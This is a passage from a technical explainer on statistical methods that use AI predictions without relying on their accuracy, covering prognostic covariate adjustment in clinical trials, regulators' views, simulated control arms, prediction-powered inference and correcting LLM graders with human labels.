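If the score predicts better on one treatment than on the other, r in this rule is the average of the two correlations. Models trained on placebo patients often have this weakness. *Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials* tested a model of Alzheimer's disease that predicted results on a common memory test. The correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.625 for control patients but only 0.125 for treated patients. The average, 0.375, gives a variance reduction of about 14%, close to the 15% reported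 in the study. Using only the correlation for control patients would have given 39%.

A useless score can slightly reduce precision, because the regression has to estimate one more slope. This increases the variance by very roughly one divided by the number of patients, or a quarter of 1% in a trial of 400. That is why the FDA warns of a possible loss of precision, and why conference slides from ISCTM, a society for trials of brain and psychiatric treatments, mention slightly lower power. Schuler and colleagues' proof that the score never hurts applies to very large trials, where the added variance vanishes.

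Schuler and colleagues prove three main results, all for large trials:

- If the treatment helps every kind of patient equally and the score is the best possible prediction of how each would fare without it, no other standard method that uses the same baseline data has a lower variance.
- If the score is imperfect, adding it to the regression never increases the variance.
- Researchers can put an upper limit on the variance from a few figures, namely the correlation and the scatter of outcomes on each treatment. They can therefore estimate the gain before the trial starts.

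The second result is limited when the regression already includes the patients' ordinary measurements, because the score then helps only if it contains information that a linear combination of those measurements misses. For example, suppose both very low and very high blood pressure predict a bad outcome. A straight line cannot capture this pattern, but a score from a flexible AI can.

### Simulated trials

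Schuler and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials, where they knew the true effect. Each trial had 500 patients in two equal groups, with ten baseline measurements per patient. They trained the AI, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees), on 10,000 simulated past patients. They ran 10,000 trials for each of six scenarios and recorded the average squared error of the estimated effect, where lower is better.

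| Scenario | No adjustment | Ordinary measurements | Ordinary measurements and AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with curved relationships | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Strong treatment effect | 0.075 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Straight-line relationships | 0.037 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Effect differs between patients | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.047 |
| Past data record a different outcome | 0.079 | 0.054 | 0.038 |
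| Past patients differ from trial patients | 0.255 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

In the baseline scenario, the score cut the squared error to about a third of that with ordinary adjustment. It added nothing when the relationships were straight lines, as the theory predicts, or when the past patients differed from those in the trial.

When the treatment effect differed between patients, ordinary adjustment gave no gain, while the score gave a modest one. This can happen if a measurement predicts good results on one treatment and bad results on the other, because the corrections then cancel out. But the settings printed in the paper are for a milder case, in which ordinary adjustment should have reduced the error to about 0.03. Either the settings or the results probably contain a mistake.

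The scenario closest to a misleading AI is the one where the past data record a different outcome. In that scenario, the straight-line part of the relationship between the measurements and the outcome ran in the opposite direction for the past patients, but the score still reduced the error from 0.054 to 0.038. None of the scenarios used a completely worthless model, though, and the published results measure error rather than how often the method finds an effect that doesn't exist. The guarantee for bad models therefore depends on the proof, and the simulations mainly show how much a reasonable model can help.

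### Real trials

Schuler and colleagues also reanalysed a trial of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, in 402 people with Alzheimer's disease. In the trial, 238 people received DHA and 164 received a placebo. The reanalysis used a random forest trained on 6,919 other patients to predict how much each participant's score on the ADAS-Cog 11, a cognitive test, would worsen over 18 months.

| Analysis | Estimated effect | Half-width of the 95% interval |
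|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.10 | 2.02 |
| 37 ordinary measurements | 0.58 | 1.72 |
| The same measurements and the AI score | 0.56 | 1.69 |

Adjusting for the ordinary measurements reduced the variance by about 27%, and adding the AI score reduced the remaining variance by only about 3%. This comparison somewhat understates the score's value, because few trials adjust for 37 measurements, and a single score that replaced them all would be more convenient. But Schuler and colleagues did not report an analysis with the score alone, so their results do not show how well it would have replaced them.

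No analysis found a significant effect of DHA. Adjustment moved the estimate from −0.10 to 0.58. This change is well within the error bars, but it shows why researchers must choose one analysis in advance. Suppose a drug has no effect and the score has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes. A researcher who runs the analysis both with and without the score, and reports whichever gives a significant result, has a type I error rate of about 7% instead of 5%, even though each analysis is valid by itself.

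A later test used AWARE, a trial by the drug company AbbVie that gave 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease a placebo or one of three doses of the drug tilavonemab. After the trial ended, a team from AbbVie and Unlearn scored the participants with Unlearn's model (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025, *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology*). The scores correlated at 0.36 and 0.31 with the participants' decline on two dementia scales after 96 weeks. Adjusting for the scores reduced the remaining variance by about 11%. Yang and colleagues put the reduction at 9 to 15%, which narrows an interval by about 5 to 8%.

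Unlearn reports a somewhat larger gain for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. According to *The scientific intelligence layer for clinical development*, the company's scores reduced the variance by 18% in a reanalysis of a 513-participant trial of the antibiotic ceftriaxone.

These gains may not need an elaborate AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review of work on dementia, reports that an independent method that looks up the most similar past patients gave savings comparable to those in the companies' reanalyses. A research team can try a method this simple first, since it has the same guarantee as an elaborate AI.

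There is still little evidence from trials designed around a score from the start. Unlearn lists an early-phase ALS study by an unnamed drug company in which the score is part of the design, but gives no results. Unlearn also applied its Alzheimer's model to a small phase 2a trial by the Belgian firm remynd, according to an April 2025 company statement on Business Wire, which does not present this as the trial's planned main analysis. Larger companies are still exploring the idea. Move the Needle's *Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft explore digital patient twins for drug trials* (2026) describes a partnership, announced in October, to investigate whether such forecasts are feasible, starting with lung disease.

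Yang and colleagues classify the AWARE result as exploratory because the researchers added the score after the trial. They would have accepted the same analysis as primary evidence, which can decide whether a drug works, if the researchers had specified it before anyone knew who had received the drug.

### What regulators accept

The European Medicines Agency reviewed PROCOVA at Unlearn's request. In the *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the agency's committee accepted the method for the main analysis of randomised phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a test score or blood pressure. The committee found that control of type I errors, unbiased estimates and the coverage of confidence intervals do not depend on which model the researchers choose or how well it performs. The zero trust guarantee therefore holds for PROCOVA, provided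 the trial is large enough.

The EMA was more cautious about the benefit. It declined to approve any general procedure for building the model, because nobody can foresee whether a model will predict well in a new disease or after treatments have changed. It also expects companies to justify using PROCOVA over the simpler options of adjusting for a few ordinary measurements or not adjusting at all. The committee added that nobody fully understands how precision is affected when a regression includes both the score and measurements used to calculate it.

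In its 2023 guidance, the US FDA recommends adjusting for the baseline data that best predict the outcome and tells companies to specify the analysis before they see results by treatment. It also says the guidance does not address machine learning methods for adjustment, which left the status of AI scores unclear.

Unlearn asked the FDA to review PROCOVA in a pilot programme for new methods, but the FDA declined because its guidance already covered the method. *US FDA comments on Unlearn’s PROCOVA methodology* (Fisher, 2024) reproduces the agency's comments. The FDA regards PROCOVA as a special case of ordinary regression adjustment and considers it valid if the score comes from independent external data and the researchers specify it in advance. It adds that whether PROCOVA is more precise than traditional adjustment depends on how well the score predicts outcomes in the trial's patients.

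## Where the guarantee for clinical trials stops

A bad prognostic score cannot make a randomised comparison invalid, but the trial can end up too small if researchers enrol fewer patients because they count on the AI's predictions.

### Power in a smaller trial

Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients for 90% power without a score. The researchers expect the score to correlate at 0.5 with the outcomes, which would cut the variance by 25%, so they enrol only 750 patients. If the true correlation is zero, power falls to about 80%, and the chance of missing a drug that works doubles from 10% to about 20%.

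Power depends on the true effect divided by its standard error. For 90% power, this ratio must be about 3.24, which is the 1.96 needed for a significant result plus a margin of 1.28. With 750 patients and a useless score, the ratio is 3.24 × √0.75, or 2.81, and the margin shrinks to 0.85. If the drug has no effect, the ratio is zero however many patients take part, so the type I error rate stays at 5%. The 95% confidence interval also remains valid, but it is about 15% wider than planned.

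A trial planned around a higher correlation can lose more power if the actual correlation is lower. Unlearn told the EMA that correlations of 0.5 and even 0.8 were realistic. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 would allow a trial of 360 patients. If the actual correlation were only 0.36, as Unlearn estimated for one of its own Alzheimer's models, the trial's power would be about 55%.

Researchers who keep all 1,000 patients avoid this risk. A useless score leaves them with 90% power, and a score with a correlation of 0.5 gives them 96%. The validity of the smaller trial still requires no trust in the AI, but its power requires limited trust. A company that wants the smaller trial can measure the correlation partway through and enrol more patients if it is lower than expected, as long as nobody making the decision sees the results broken down by treatment group.

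### Choosing the safety factors

The EMA accepts a smaller trial if the calculation allows for uncertainty about the score. Unlearn's *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021* (2021) reproduces rules for this from the company's handbook for trial statisticians. The statistician multiplies the expected correlation, r, by a safety factor λ (lambda) below 1, and the expected standard deviation of the outcomes by a factor γ (gamma) of 1 or more. The size of the trial is then:

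*patients with the score = γ² × (1 − λ²r²) × patients without it*

The choice of λ depends on how well the developers have tested the model:

- About 0.95 if the correlation was similar in the training data and in at least two separate sets of patients like those in the trial.
- About 0.90 if they had only one such separate set.
- Lower still if the correlation in the separate data is less than 90% of the correlation in the training data.

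The statistician then repeats the calculation, lowering λ by about 0.05 for each of three warning signs: standard care may have changed since the developers collected their data, important measurements may be missing more often in the new trial, or the score may include a measurement that predicts who will respond to the drug. In the last case, the score may work less well for treated patients, so they get their own lower λ. The handbook advises against PROCOVA if there are no separate data, while the EMA's opinion also mentions a λ of 0.5 for a model developed and tested on the same data.

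The table applies these factors to the trial of 1,000 patients, with an expected correlation of 0.5 and γ at 1.

| λ | Patients | Power if the true correlation is 0.3 | Power if it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safety factor) | 750 | 84% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 775 | 85% | 81% |
| 0.90 | 798 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.80 | 840 | 88% | 84% |
| 0.50 | 938 | 91% | 88% |

The usual factors therefore protect against a score that performs slightly worse than expected, but not against a useless one. A γ of 1.1 would make each trial 21% larger.

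When Unlearn reanalyzed the DHA trial, it set λ to 0.9, and the EMA found no clear rationale for that choice. The estimated correlations for the two models were 0.36 and 0.43, so the planned savings were only about 10% and 15%. The EMA considers it more informative to calculate power under a range of assumptions than to rely on two factors.

Trials also need enough patients to reveal side effects, however good the score is. If a side effect strikes one patient in 200, a trial with 500 people on the drug has a 92% chance of seeing at least one case, and one with 375 has an 85% chance. Minutes published by EFSPI (2026), a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, record that regulators' statisticians doubted whether companies should make trials smaller at all because of baseline data. They also disliked scores that nobody can interpret. The industry side answered that a score used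 only for precision need not be interpretable. That seems right for validity, since random assignment works just as well with a score nobody understands, but it doesn't address the risk that a smaller trial will miss side effects.

### Freedman's criticism and Lin's reply

How researchers adjust for the score also matters. In *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, Freedman (2008) objected that randomisation does not justify the assumptions behind regression, such as that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. He showed that the adjusted estimate has a small bias, which disappears as the trial grows. Even in large trials, the usual formula can give the wrong error bars, and adjustment can make the estimate less precise.

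The error bars go wrong when the groups differ in both size and scatter. Suppose a model trained on placebo patients predicts the control group better, so that after adjustment the outcomes have a standard deviation of 8 on the control treatment and 10 on the drug. The usual formula assumes the same scatter in both groups. In a trial of 400 patients, a test that should have a type I error rate of 5% then has these rates:

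| Patients on the drug | Patients on the control | Actual type I error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 8% |
| 200 | 200 | 5% |
| 300 | 100 | 3% |

Adjusting for the score can make the estimate less precise in the same kind of trial. Suppose 100 patients receive the drug and 300 the control, and the score has a correlation of 0.6 with outcomes on the control but none with outcomes on the drug. Chance differences between the groups' average scores come mostly from the smaller group, where the scores are unrelated to the outcomes. The regression still corrects for these differences, using a slope estimated mainly from the control patients. If outcomes vary equally on both treatments, the variance of the estimated effect is about 7% higher than with no adjustment.

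Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, showed that these problems are minor or easy to fix in large trials. Researchers can give each treatment its own slope, which in this example makes the variance about 2% lower than with no adjustment. They can also use sandwich standard errors, which don't assume equal scatter. If the groups are the same size, even the ordinary regression does no harm in a large trial, because it overcorrects one group's average and undercorrects the other's, and the errors cancel. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) presents Lin's method as the resolution of the dispute. Lin still thought there were good reasons to prefer unadjusted estimates, which are more transparent and avoid the temptation to try many regressions and pick one.

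However, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises against separate slopes in the main analysis in its guideline, and its approval of PROCOVA does not cover them. The agency points out both facts in *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™) with responses* (2022). In the same document, the drug company MSD comments that statisticians don't typically use sandwich errors. A company that wants to rely on the EMA's opinion should therefore plan equal groups and write sandwich errors into the protocol.

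### Small trials

Freedman's bias matters mainly in small trials, where the error bars also need care. In a trial of 20 patients, the usual cutoff of 1.96 gives a type I error rate of nearly 7%. The EMA recommends the t-distribution, which raises the cutoff to 2.11 and brings the rate back to 5% if the errors are normally distributed. The agency also warns that sandwich standard errors can be unreliable in small trials and need a correction.

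A randomisation test avoids these approximations. A computer repeats the lottery thousands of times for the same patients, leaves every outcome as it was, and calculates the adjusted effect each time. If the drug affects nobody, the real lottery is one more draw of the same kind, so its result lands among the most extreme 5% only 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues note that such tests control the type I error rate exactly, even in small trials. But the hypothesis being tested is that the drug affects no patient, which is stricter than an average effect of zero.

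Some researchers train the AI on the trial's own patients instead of past ones. *Automated, efficient and model-free inference for randomized clinical trials* (Van Lancker, Díaz and Vansteelandt, 2024) shows that with the right method the estimated effect has little or no bias even if the predictions are bad, but the standard errors may be wrong. With flexible machine learning, reliable standard errors generally require cross-fitting, which means predicting each patient's outcome with a model trained only on other patients. PROCOVA avoids the problem by training on past patients.

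### Subgroups, leaks and dropouts

The guarantee covers the average effect in the whole trial. Unlearn's handbook warns that the same regression does not give unbiased estimates for subgroups, such as women or patients with mild disease. To estimate the effect in women, researchers have to run a separate adjusted analysis on the women alone. This is valid because the women were also assigned to treatment by lottery, but if they make up a quarter of the patients, the standard error is about twice as large as for the whole trial. Subgroup effects will be even harder to measure in a trial that enrolled fewer patients because of the score.

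Data from after the lottery can also leak into a score meant to use only baseline data. Suppose a quarter of the patients in each group missed their baseline memory test, and the clinic fills the gap with their first result after treatment began. If the drug had already raised memory results by 4 points, the treated group's average baseline is 1 point too high. If the regression has a slope of 0.5 on that baseline, it subtracts half a point from the drug's estimated effect. The EMA therefore says researchers should not use later measurements to fill in missing baseline data.

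The agency also objected that Unlearn's reanalysis of the DHA trial left out patients who had dropped out. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of a trial, but dropouts can make them differ. If side effects drive the frailest patients off a drug, those who remain may look healthier than the control group even if the drug has no benefit.

### Yes/no outcomes and survival times

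The EMA's opinion covers only outcomes on a continuous scale. For yes/no outcomes, researchers often use logistic regression, where adding a score changes which odds ratio they estimate. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Li, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the score can widen the error bars and still increase power, because the new odds ratio is usually further from 1. If the treatment has no effect, both odds ratios equal 1, so a test for any effect is still valid in large trials.

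The same problem affects the hazard ratio, which compares how fast events such as deaths occur among the patients still at risk. Suppose a drug halves every patient's death rate. Without the drug, half the patients are frail and die at a rate of 1 per year, and the rest die at a rate of 0.1. After a year, more frail patients have died in the control group than in the drug group, so a smaller share of the control group's survivors are frail. The hazard ratio among all survivors is then about 0.63, although it is 0.50 for each type of patient. Adjusting for a score that separates the two types moves the estimate towards 0.50.

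Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints*, offer a solution that keeps the hazard ratio for the whole trial. They train the AI on past patients to predict the difference between the number of events each patient had (0 or 1) and the number expected during that patient's follow-up. They use this prediction to remove predictable variation from the log-rank test, the standard comparison of survival times. In large trials, the type I error rate stays at its stated level even if the prediction is useless. The method still assumes that patients don't leave the study for reasons connected with their survival.

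### Five levels of digital twin

Companies use the term "digital twin" for much more than prognostic scores. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) sorts the uses into five levels. Jingyuan Yang of AbbVie, who wrote it, is not the Yang of Yang and colleagues.

| Level | What the AI generates | What researchers observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prognostic score | One number per patient | Baseline data, treatment and outcomes |
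| 2. Predicted trajectory | The rest of each patient's follow-up | Baseline data, treatment and early outcomes |
| 3. Virtual control | Each patient's outcomes without the drug | Baseline data and outcomes on the drug |
| 4. Synthetic population | Baseline data for individual patients | Published averages for that population |
| 5. Simulated trial | Patients and their outcomes | Nothing from the future trial |

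At level 2, the AI fills in the unfinished follow-up many times, and the company looks at how often the drug reaches its target. A bad forecast may lead the company to abandon a good drug. But the forecast doesn't make the final analysis less valid if the trial continues as planned and that analysis uses only real outcomes. Jingyuan Yang recommends testing such a model on earlier stages of trials whose later results are already known.

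Level 4 helps a company compare its drug with a competitor's when the competitor has published only averages. The AI generates plausible individual patients who match those averages. The company picks the patients in its own trial who resemble the generated ones and compares those patients' results with the competitor's. Patients were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the comparison can be wrong even if the generated patients are realistic.

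At level 5 the AI generates everything, yet the harm may be small. A company can simulate thousands of trials to choose the number of visits or patients, and then run a real randomised trial. Bad simulations lead to a badly designed trial, but the real trial's type I error rate is still 5%. A level 3 model generates less, but if it replaces the control group, its errors directly affect the estimate of the drug's effect.

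### The bias of a simulated control arm

Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome on the drug, Y(0) the outcome the same patient would have had without it, and f(X) the AI's forecast of Y(0) from the baseline data X. A trial without a control group estimates the effect by averaging Y(1) − f(X) over the treated patients. Adding and subtracting Y(0) gives:

*Y(1) − f(X) = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − f(X)]*

The first bracket is the true effect and the second is the forecast error, so the bias is the average amount by which the forecasts fall short of what would have happened without the drug. Jingyuan Yang gives the same result, although the printed formula has the opposite sign.

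The trial cannot reveal this bias because nobody observes Y(0). In the earlier example of a synthetic control arm, a drug with no effect appeared to add 5 points because the forecasts were 5 points too low. The trial's data would be the same if the forecasts were perfect and the drug added 5 points.

If the forecasts are biased, enrolling more patients raises the type I error rate. Suppose the drug has no effect, the forecasts average only 1 point too low, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 10. The type I error rate rises from 17% with 100 patients to 52% with 400 and 98% with 1,600, because the error bars shrink around the wrong value.

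Good results on past patients don't rule this out, since standard care, the mix of patients or the way doctors measure the outcome may have changed. Still, the method can work. Yang and colleagues describe a reanalysis of SORAML, a randomised trial of the drug sorafenib in leukaemia. Researchers discarded the placebo group and compared the 134 sorafenib patients with AI-generated controls, using a model trained on 1,377 other patients. The hazard ratio was 0.66, against 0.64 with the real placebo group. But the researchers could check this agreement only because the trial had a real placebo group, and their interval for the hazard ratio left out the AI model's uncertainty.

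Even a small randomised control group solves the problem, because researchers can measure the forecasts' average error among the control patients and subtract it. With 100 treated patients, 25 controls and the same scatter as before, the margin of error grows from about 2 points to about 4.4, but the interval no longer depends on the forecasts being right.

### Borrowing past patients

Trials can also recruit fewer control patients by adding the outcomes of past ones. Bayesian methods do this through a prior, which represents what researchers believe before the trial, and many of these methods give the past data less weight if it conflicts with the new data.

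Simply pooling past control patients with current ones can make false positives more likely. Suppose a trial has 100 patients on each treatment, their scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the researchers add 100 past control patients. If the past patients are comparable to the current controls, the power to detect a 4-point effect rises from 81% to 90%. If they would have scored 2 points lower than the current controls for some hidden reason, the type I error rate rises from 5% to 13%. Researchers could test for such a gap before pooling, but with these numbers they would find it only about 29% of the time.

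Zhou and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that, under very general conditions, no borrowing method can increase power while keeping the type I error rate at its stated level. PROCOVA avoids this limit because it uses past patients' data only to calculate a baseline score, and their outcomes never enter the comparison. Zhou and colleagues add that the US FDA, under its 2026 guidance on Bayesian methods, may waive formal control of type I errors in limited, well-justified settings, but still expects companies to study the likely bias and wrong decisions beforehand.

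In a reanalysis of DEVOTE, a trial of two insulins in 7,637 people with diabetes, simply adding patients from an insurance database reversed the direction of the two-year result, according to Yang and colleagues. Adding them with a method that estimates and removes the bias gave a difference in major heart problems of −0.65 percentage points at 18 months, with an interval from −1.29 to −0.001. The trial alone gave −0.70, with an interval from −1.89 to 0.48. The narrower interval just excludes zero, but it is reliable only if the model of the bias is right.

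### When evidence without a full control group is enough

Yang and colleagues propose weighing such evidence by whether the analysis still contains a randomised comparison for the exact question, and whether the researchers stated their key assumption in advance and can check it. They could check it with a direct test, for example, or by calculating how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn the result.

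When a randomised trial is feasible and ethical, evidence must meet both conditions to be primary, and any rule for borrowing data must limit the bias it can add. Evidence that meets only the second condition can support a trial but not replace it. Evidence that fails the second is exploratory. The DEVOTE reanalysis is exploratory because nobody planned it in advance. SORAML with generated controls meets neither condition. Planning it in advance would not be enough, because researchers still could not probe the biases the model inherited from its training data.

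There is some evidence for the supportive category. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used insurance records to imitate 32 randomised trials, registering every protocol beforehand. Its results had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the 16 trials it could imitate closely, but only 0.53 with those of the rest.

Yang and colleagues make an exception for rare or severe diseases in which a randomised trial is impossible or unethical. There may be too few patients for two groups, or doctors may be unwilling to give a dying child a placebo. In a review of selected fields of medicine, 45 FDA approvals between 2000 and 2019 relied on controls from outside the trial, and 80% of these were for rare diseases. Simulated controls can serve the same purpose and have the same weakness. Under the exception, such evidence can be primary if it meets the second condition, if doctors know the normal course of the disease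 well, and if the effect is too large for any plausible bias to explain.

For example, suppose 10% of untreated children with some disease survive to age two, and 16 of 20 treated children do. Even if 10% were a bad forecast for these children and 40% would have survived untreated, the chance of 16 or more survivors would be about 1 in 3,000. If only 5 of the 20 had survived, better general care could easily explain the difference.

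## Correcting many AI labels with a few true ones

A small control group can correct a biased AI forecast, and the same idea works whenever an AI can label a whole collection but people can label only a small part of it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method, usually shortened to PPI. The trusted step is collecting true labels for a random sample.

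### The procedure

Suppose a housing regulator has 100,000 complaints from tenants and wants to know what share of them are about damp. Nobody has time to read them all, so the regulator does the following:

1. Choose an AI and its instructions, and change neither afterwards.
2. Let the AI label all 100,000 complaints. It marks 30% of them as damp.
3. Draw 500 complaints at random.
4. Have staff read these 500 and record the true labels without seeing the AI's.
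5. Calculate the AI's average error in the sample.
6. Subtract that error from the AI's 30%.
7. Calculate the confidence interval from the scatter of the errors.

The staff's results for the 500 complaints are:

| | Really about damp | Not about damp |
|---|---|---|
| AI marked as damp | 105 | 40 |
| AI did not mark as damp | 10 | 345 |

The AI wrongly marked 40 complaints and missed 10, so its count is 30 too high. That is 6% of 500, and the corrected estimate is 30% − 6% = 24%. As a formula:

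*estimate = (average of f over the whole collection) − (average of f − Y over the sample)*

f is the AI's label and Y is the true label, where 1 means damp and 0 means anything else, so each error f − Y is 1, −1 or 0. The errors have a variance of 50/500 − 0.06², or 0.0964, so the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0964/500), about 2.7 percentage points.

Without the AI, the regulator would have only the staff's labels. Staff found damp in 115 of the 500 complaints, which gives an estimate of 23% with a margin of 3.7 points. They would have to read about 900 complaints to reduce the margin to 2.7 points. With only the AI's labels, the regulator would get a wrong estimate of 30%, and the usual formula would give a misleadingly small margin of 0.3 points.

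The AI's labels help show how closely the sample matches the full set of complaints. The AI marked 30% of all complaints as being about damp but only 29% of those in the sample, so the sample probably contains slightly too few complaints about damp. The correction adds this one percentage point difference to the staff's 23%, giving 24%.

This method corrects only the average. The regulator still doesn't know which of the 30,000 marked complaints the AI got wrong, and would need a different method to get ranges for single cases.

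### Why the estimate is unbiased for any AI

In a random sample, every complaint has the same chance of selection. Over all possible samples, the average of f − Y therefore equals its average over the whole collection:

*E[average of f − Y in the sample] = (average of f in the collection) − (average of Y in the collection)*

When the regulator subtracts this from the average of f in the collection, f cancels and leaves the average of Y, which is the true share of complaints about damp. The argument assumes nothing about the AI except that its labels don't depend on which complaints end up in the sample.

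Suppose the true share is 24% and a broken AI marks every complaint as damp. The AI's share is 100%, but staff find that about 76% of its labels are wrong, so the corrected estimate is again about 24%. The margin of error is the same as with the staff's labels alone, because an AI that always gives the same label adds neither information nor noise.

An AI that flips a coin for each complaint is worse. The variance of its errors is 0.43 (0.25 from the coin plus 0.18 from the true labels), which widens the margin to about 5.8 points. The 95% interval still contains the truth 95% of the time, but the regulator would have had a margin of only 3.7 points by ignoring the AI and using the true labels alone.

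### An old method from survey sampling

Survey statisticians have known this estimate since the 1970s. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the PPI formula for an average is identical to one that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976 as the difference estimator. The predictions in the 1976 version came from a statistical model that used facts known about everyone, such as census records. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this origin. They applied the idea to AI models whose inner workings nobody has to understand, and extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

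The two traditions define the interval slightly differently. In survey sampling, it is for the share among these 100,000 complaints, and the variance is slightly smaller because staff have read 0.5% of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the 100,000 as a sample from a larger population, such as all the complaints tenants might send under the same conditions, which adds a small term to the variance for random variation in that sample. Both methods give 2.7 points here, but the difference matters when staff check a large part of a small collection.

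Mozer argues that PPI users can borrow other tools from survey sampling, including a rule for deciding which items to check. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that samplers should take more items from groups where the results vary more. In our example, staff found damp in 72% of the complaints the AI had marked and 3% of the others. The marked complaints are therefore much less predictable, so Neyman's rule gives them 268 of the 500 checks, although they make up only 30% of the collection. If staff draw at random within each group and weight the two results by the groups' sizes, the margin falls to about 2.2 points. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the AI's groups are meaningless, although the interval may then be wider than with an ordinary random sample.

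### Giving a poor AI less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, tried to remove the penalty for using a bad AI. They start from the true labels and let the AI contribute only as much as it deserves:

*estimate = (average of Y in the sample) + λ × (average of f in the collection − average of f in the sample)*

With λ (lambda) at 1, this is ordinary PPI. With λ at 0, it ignores the AI. The best value is:

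*λ = covariance of Y and f / ((1 + n/N) × variance of f)*

The covariance measures how strongly the AI's labels and the true labels vary together. n is the number of checked items, and N is the number of items in the collection. For the damp complaints, λ is about 0.68, so the estimate becomes 23% + 0.68 × 1%, or 23.7%, and the margin falls from 2.7 to about 2.5 points. With the coin-flipping AI, λ would be close to zero, and the margin would be close to the 3.7 points that staff can achieve alone.

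An AI that usually gives the opposite of the right answer gets a negative λ and is as useful as one that is usually right. If the collection is much larger than the sample, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times what it would be with the true labels alone, where r is the correlation between the AI's labels and the true ones. The same rule applies to prognostic scores in a trial. According to Mozer, PPI++ is also equivalent to an older method from survey sampling, the generalised regression estimator.

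Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic tested the method on simulated outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. They made the predictions by adding random noise to the true outcomes. The table shows the variance the formulas imply for a very large collection, as a percentage of the variance from true labels alone.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Variance with ordinary PPI | Variance with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
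| 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 400% | 80% |

In their simulations, PPI++ matched ordinary PPI when the noise was low, clearly beat both alternatives at the middle level, and performed much like the true labels alone when the noise was high. Ordinary PPI can therefore fail to benefit from a reasonably accurate AI. A formula given by Song and colleagues implies that ordinary PPI beats the true labels alone only if the best λ is above about one half.

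### When there are few true labels

The PPI++ paper's claim that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data" holds only in large samples, because λ has to be estimated from the checked items. With only 20 checked items, a useless AI can look useful by luck.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the cost exactly. If the outcomes and predictions follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and the collection is very large, PPI++ beats the true labels alone only if the correlation, positive or negative, is stronger than:

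*1 / √(n − 2)*

With 27 checked items, the correlation must exceed 1/√25, or 0.2. Statisticians can also split the checked items in half, use each half to choose λ for the other, and average the two estimates. This makes the intervals more reliable but raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

| Checked items | Correlation needed | Correlation needed with separate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
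| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Most AIs worth considering will pass these thresholds, and one that fails adds little variance. With 27 checked items, a completely useless AI raises the variance by about 4%, whereas the coin-flipping AI more than doubled it under ordinary PPI.

A more serious problem for zero trust use is that the interval can be too narrow. If the same items are used both to choose λ and to estimate the variance, the usual formula always gives a smaller variance than for the true labels alone, even when the real variance is larger. Mani and colleagues showed this with predictions based on AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein structure. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, but with 20 checked items the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Intervals from separate halves of the items, or from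 the true labels alone, did better. With a small sample, it is safer to use separate halves or fix λ in advance, since the estimate is exactly unbiased for any λ chosen beforehand.

The formula can also give too narrow an interval when AI errors are rare. Suppose staff check 500 complaints and find no errors. The scatter of the errors is then zero, so the interval has almost no width. But 500 checks without an error are still compatible with an error rate of about 0.6%, so the true share could easily be half a point away from the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues also provide intervals that don't rely on large-sample approximations, and these are the better choice here.

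People who expect the AI to be accurate can use that belief without giving up the guarantee. *FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) lets the user state in advance how large the AI's average error is likely to be. The confidence interval is narrower if the guess is right and can be wider if it is wrong, but in large samples it contains the truth at the stated rate for any guess.

### AI graders

Developers often ask another language model to grade an AI system's answers. Such a grader can score thousands of answers cheaply, but *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that language models tend to give similar grades to everything and avoid the extremes. Developers can correct for this by having people grade a random sample of the answers.

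Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the correction in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), using six sets of machine translations that people had already graded in full. They repeatedly hid all but 20 to 200 of the human grades and used automatic grades for 800 other texts to estimate how much better one translation system was than another. With GEMBA, a grader based on a language model, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human grades alone.

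They also calculated how much human grading an automatic grader saves. If automatic grades are plentiful, the share of human grades saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.63 saves about 40%, while 0.3 saves only 9%. Having people grade both systems on the same texts also makes the corrected estimates more precise. Using different texts increased their variance by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

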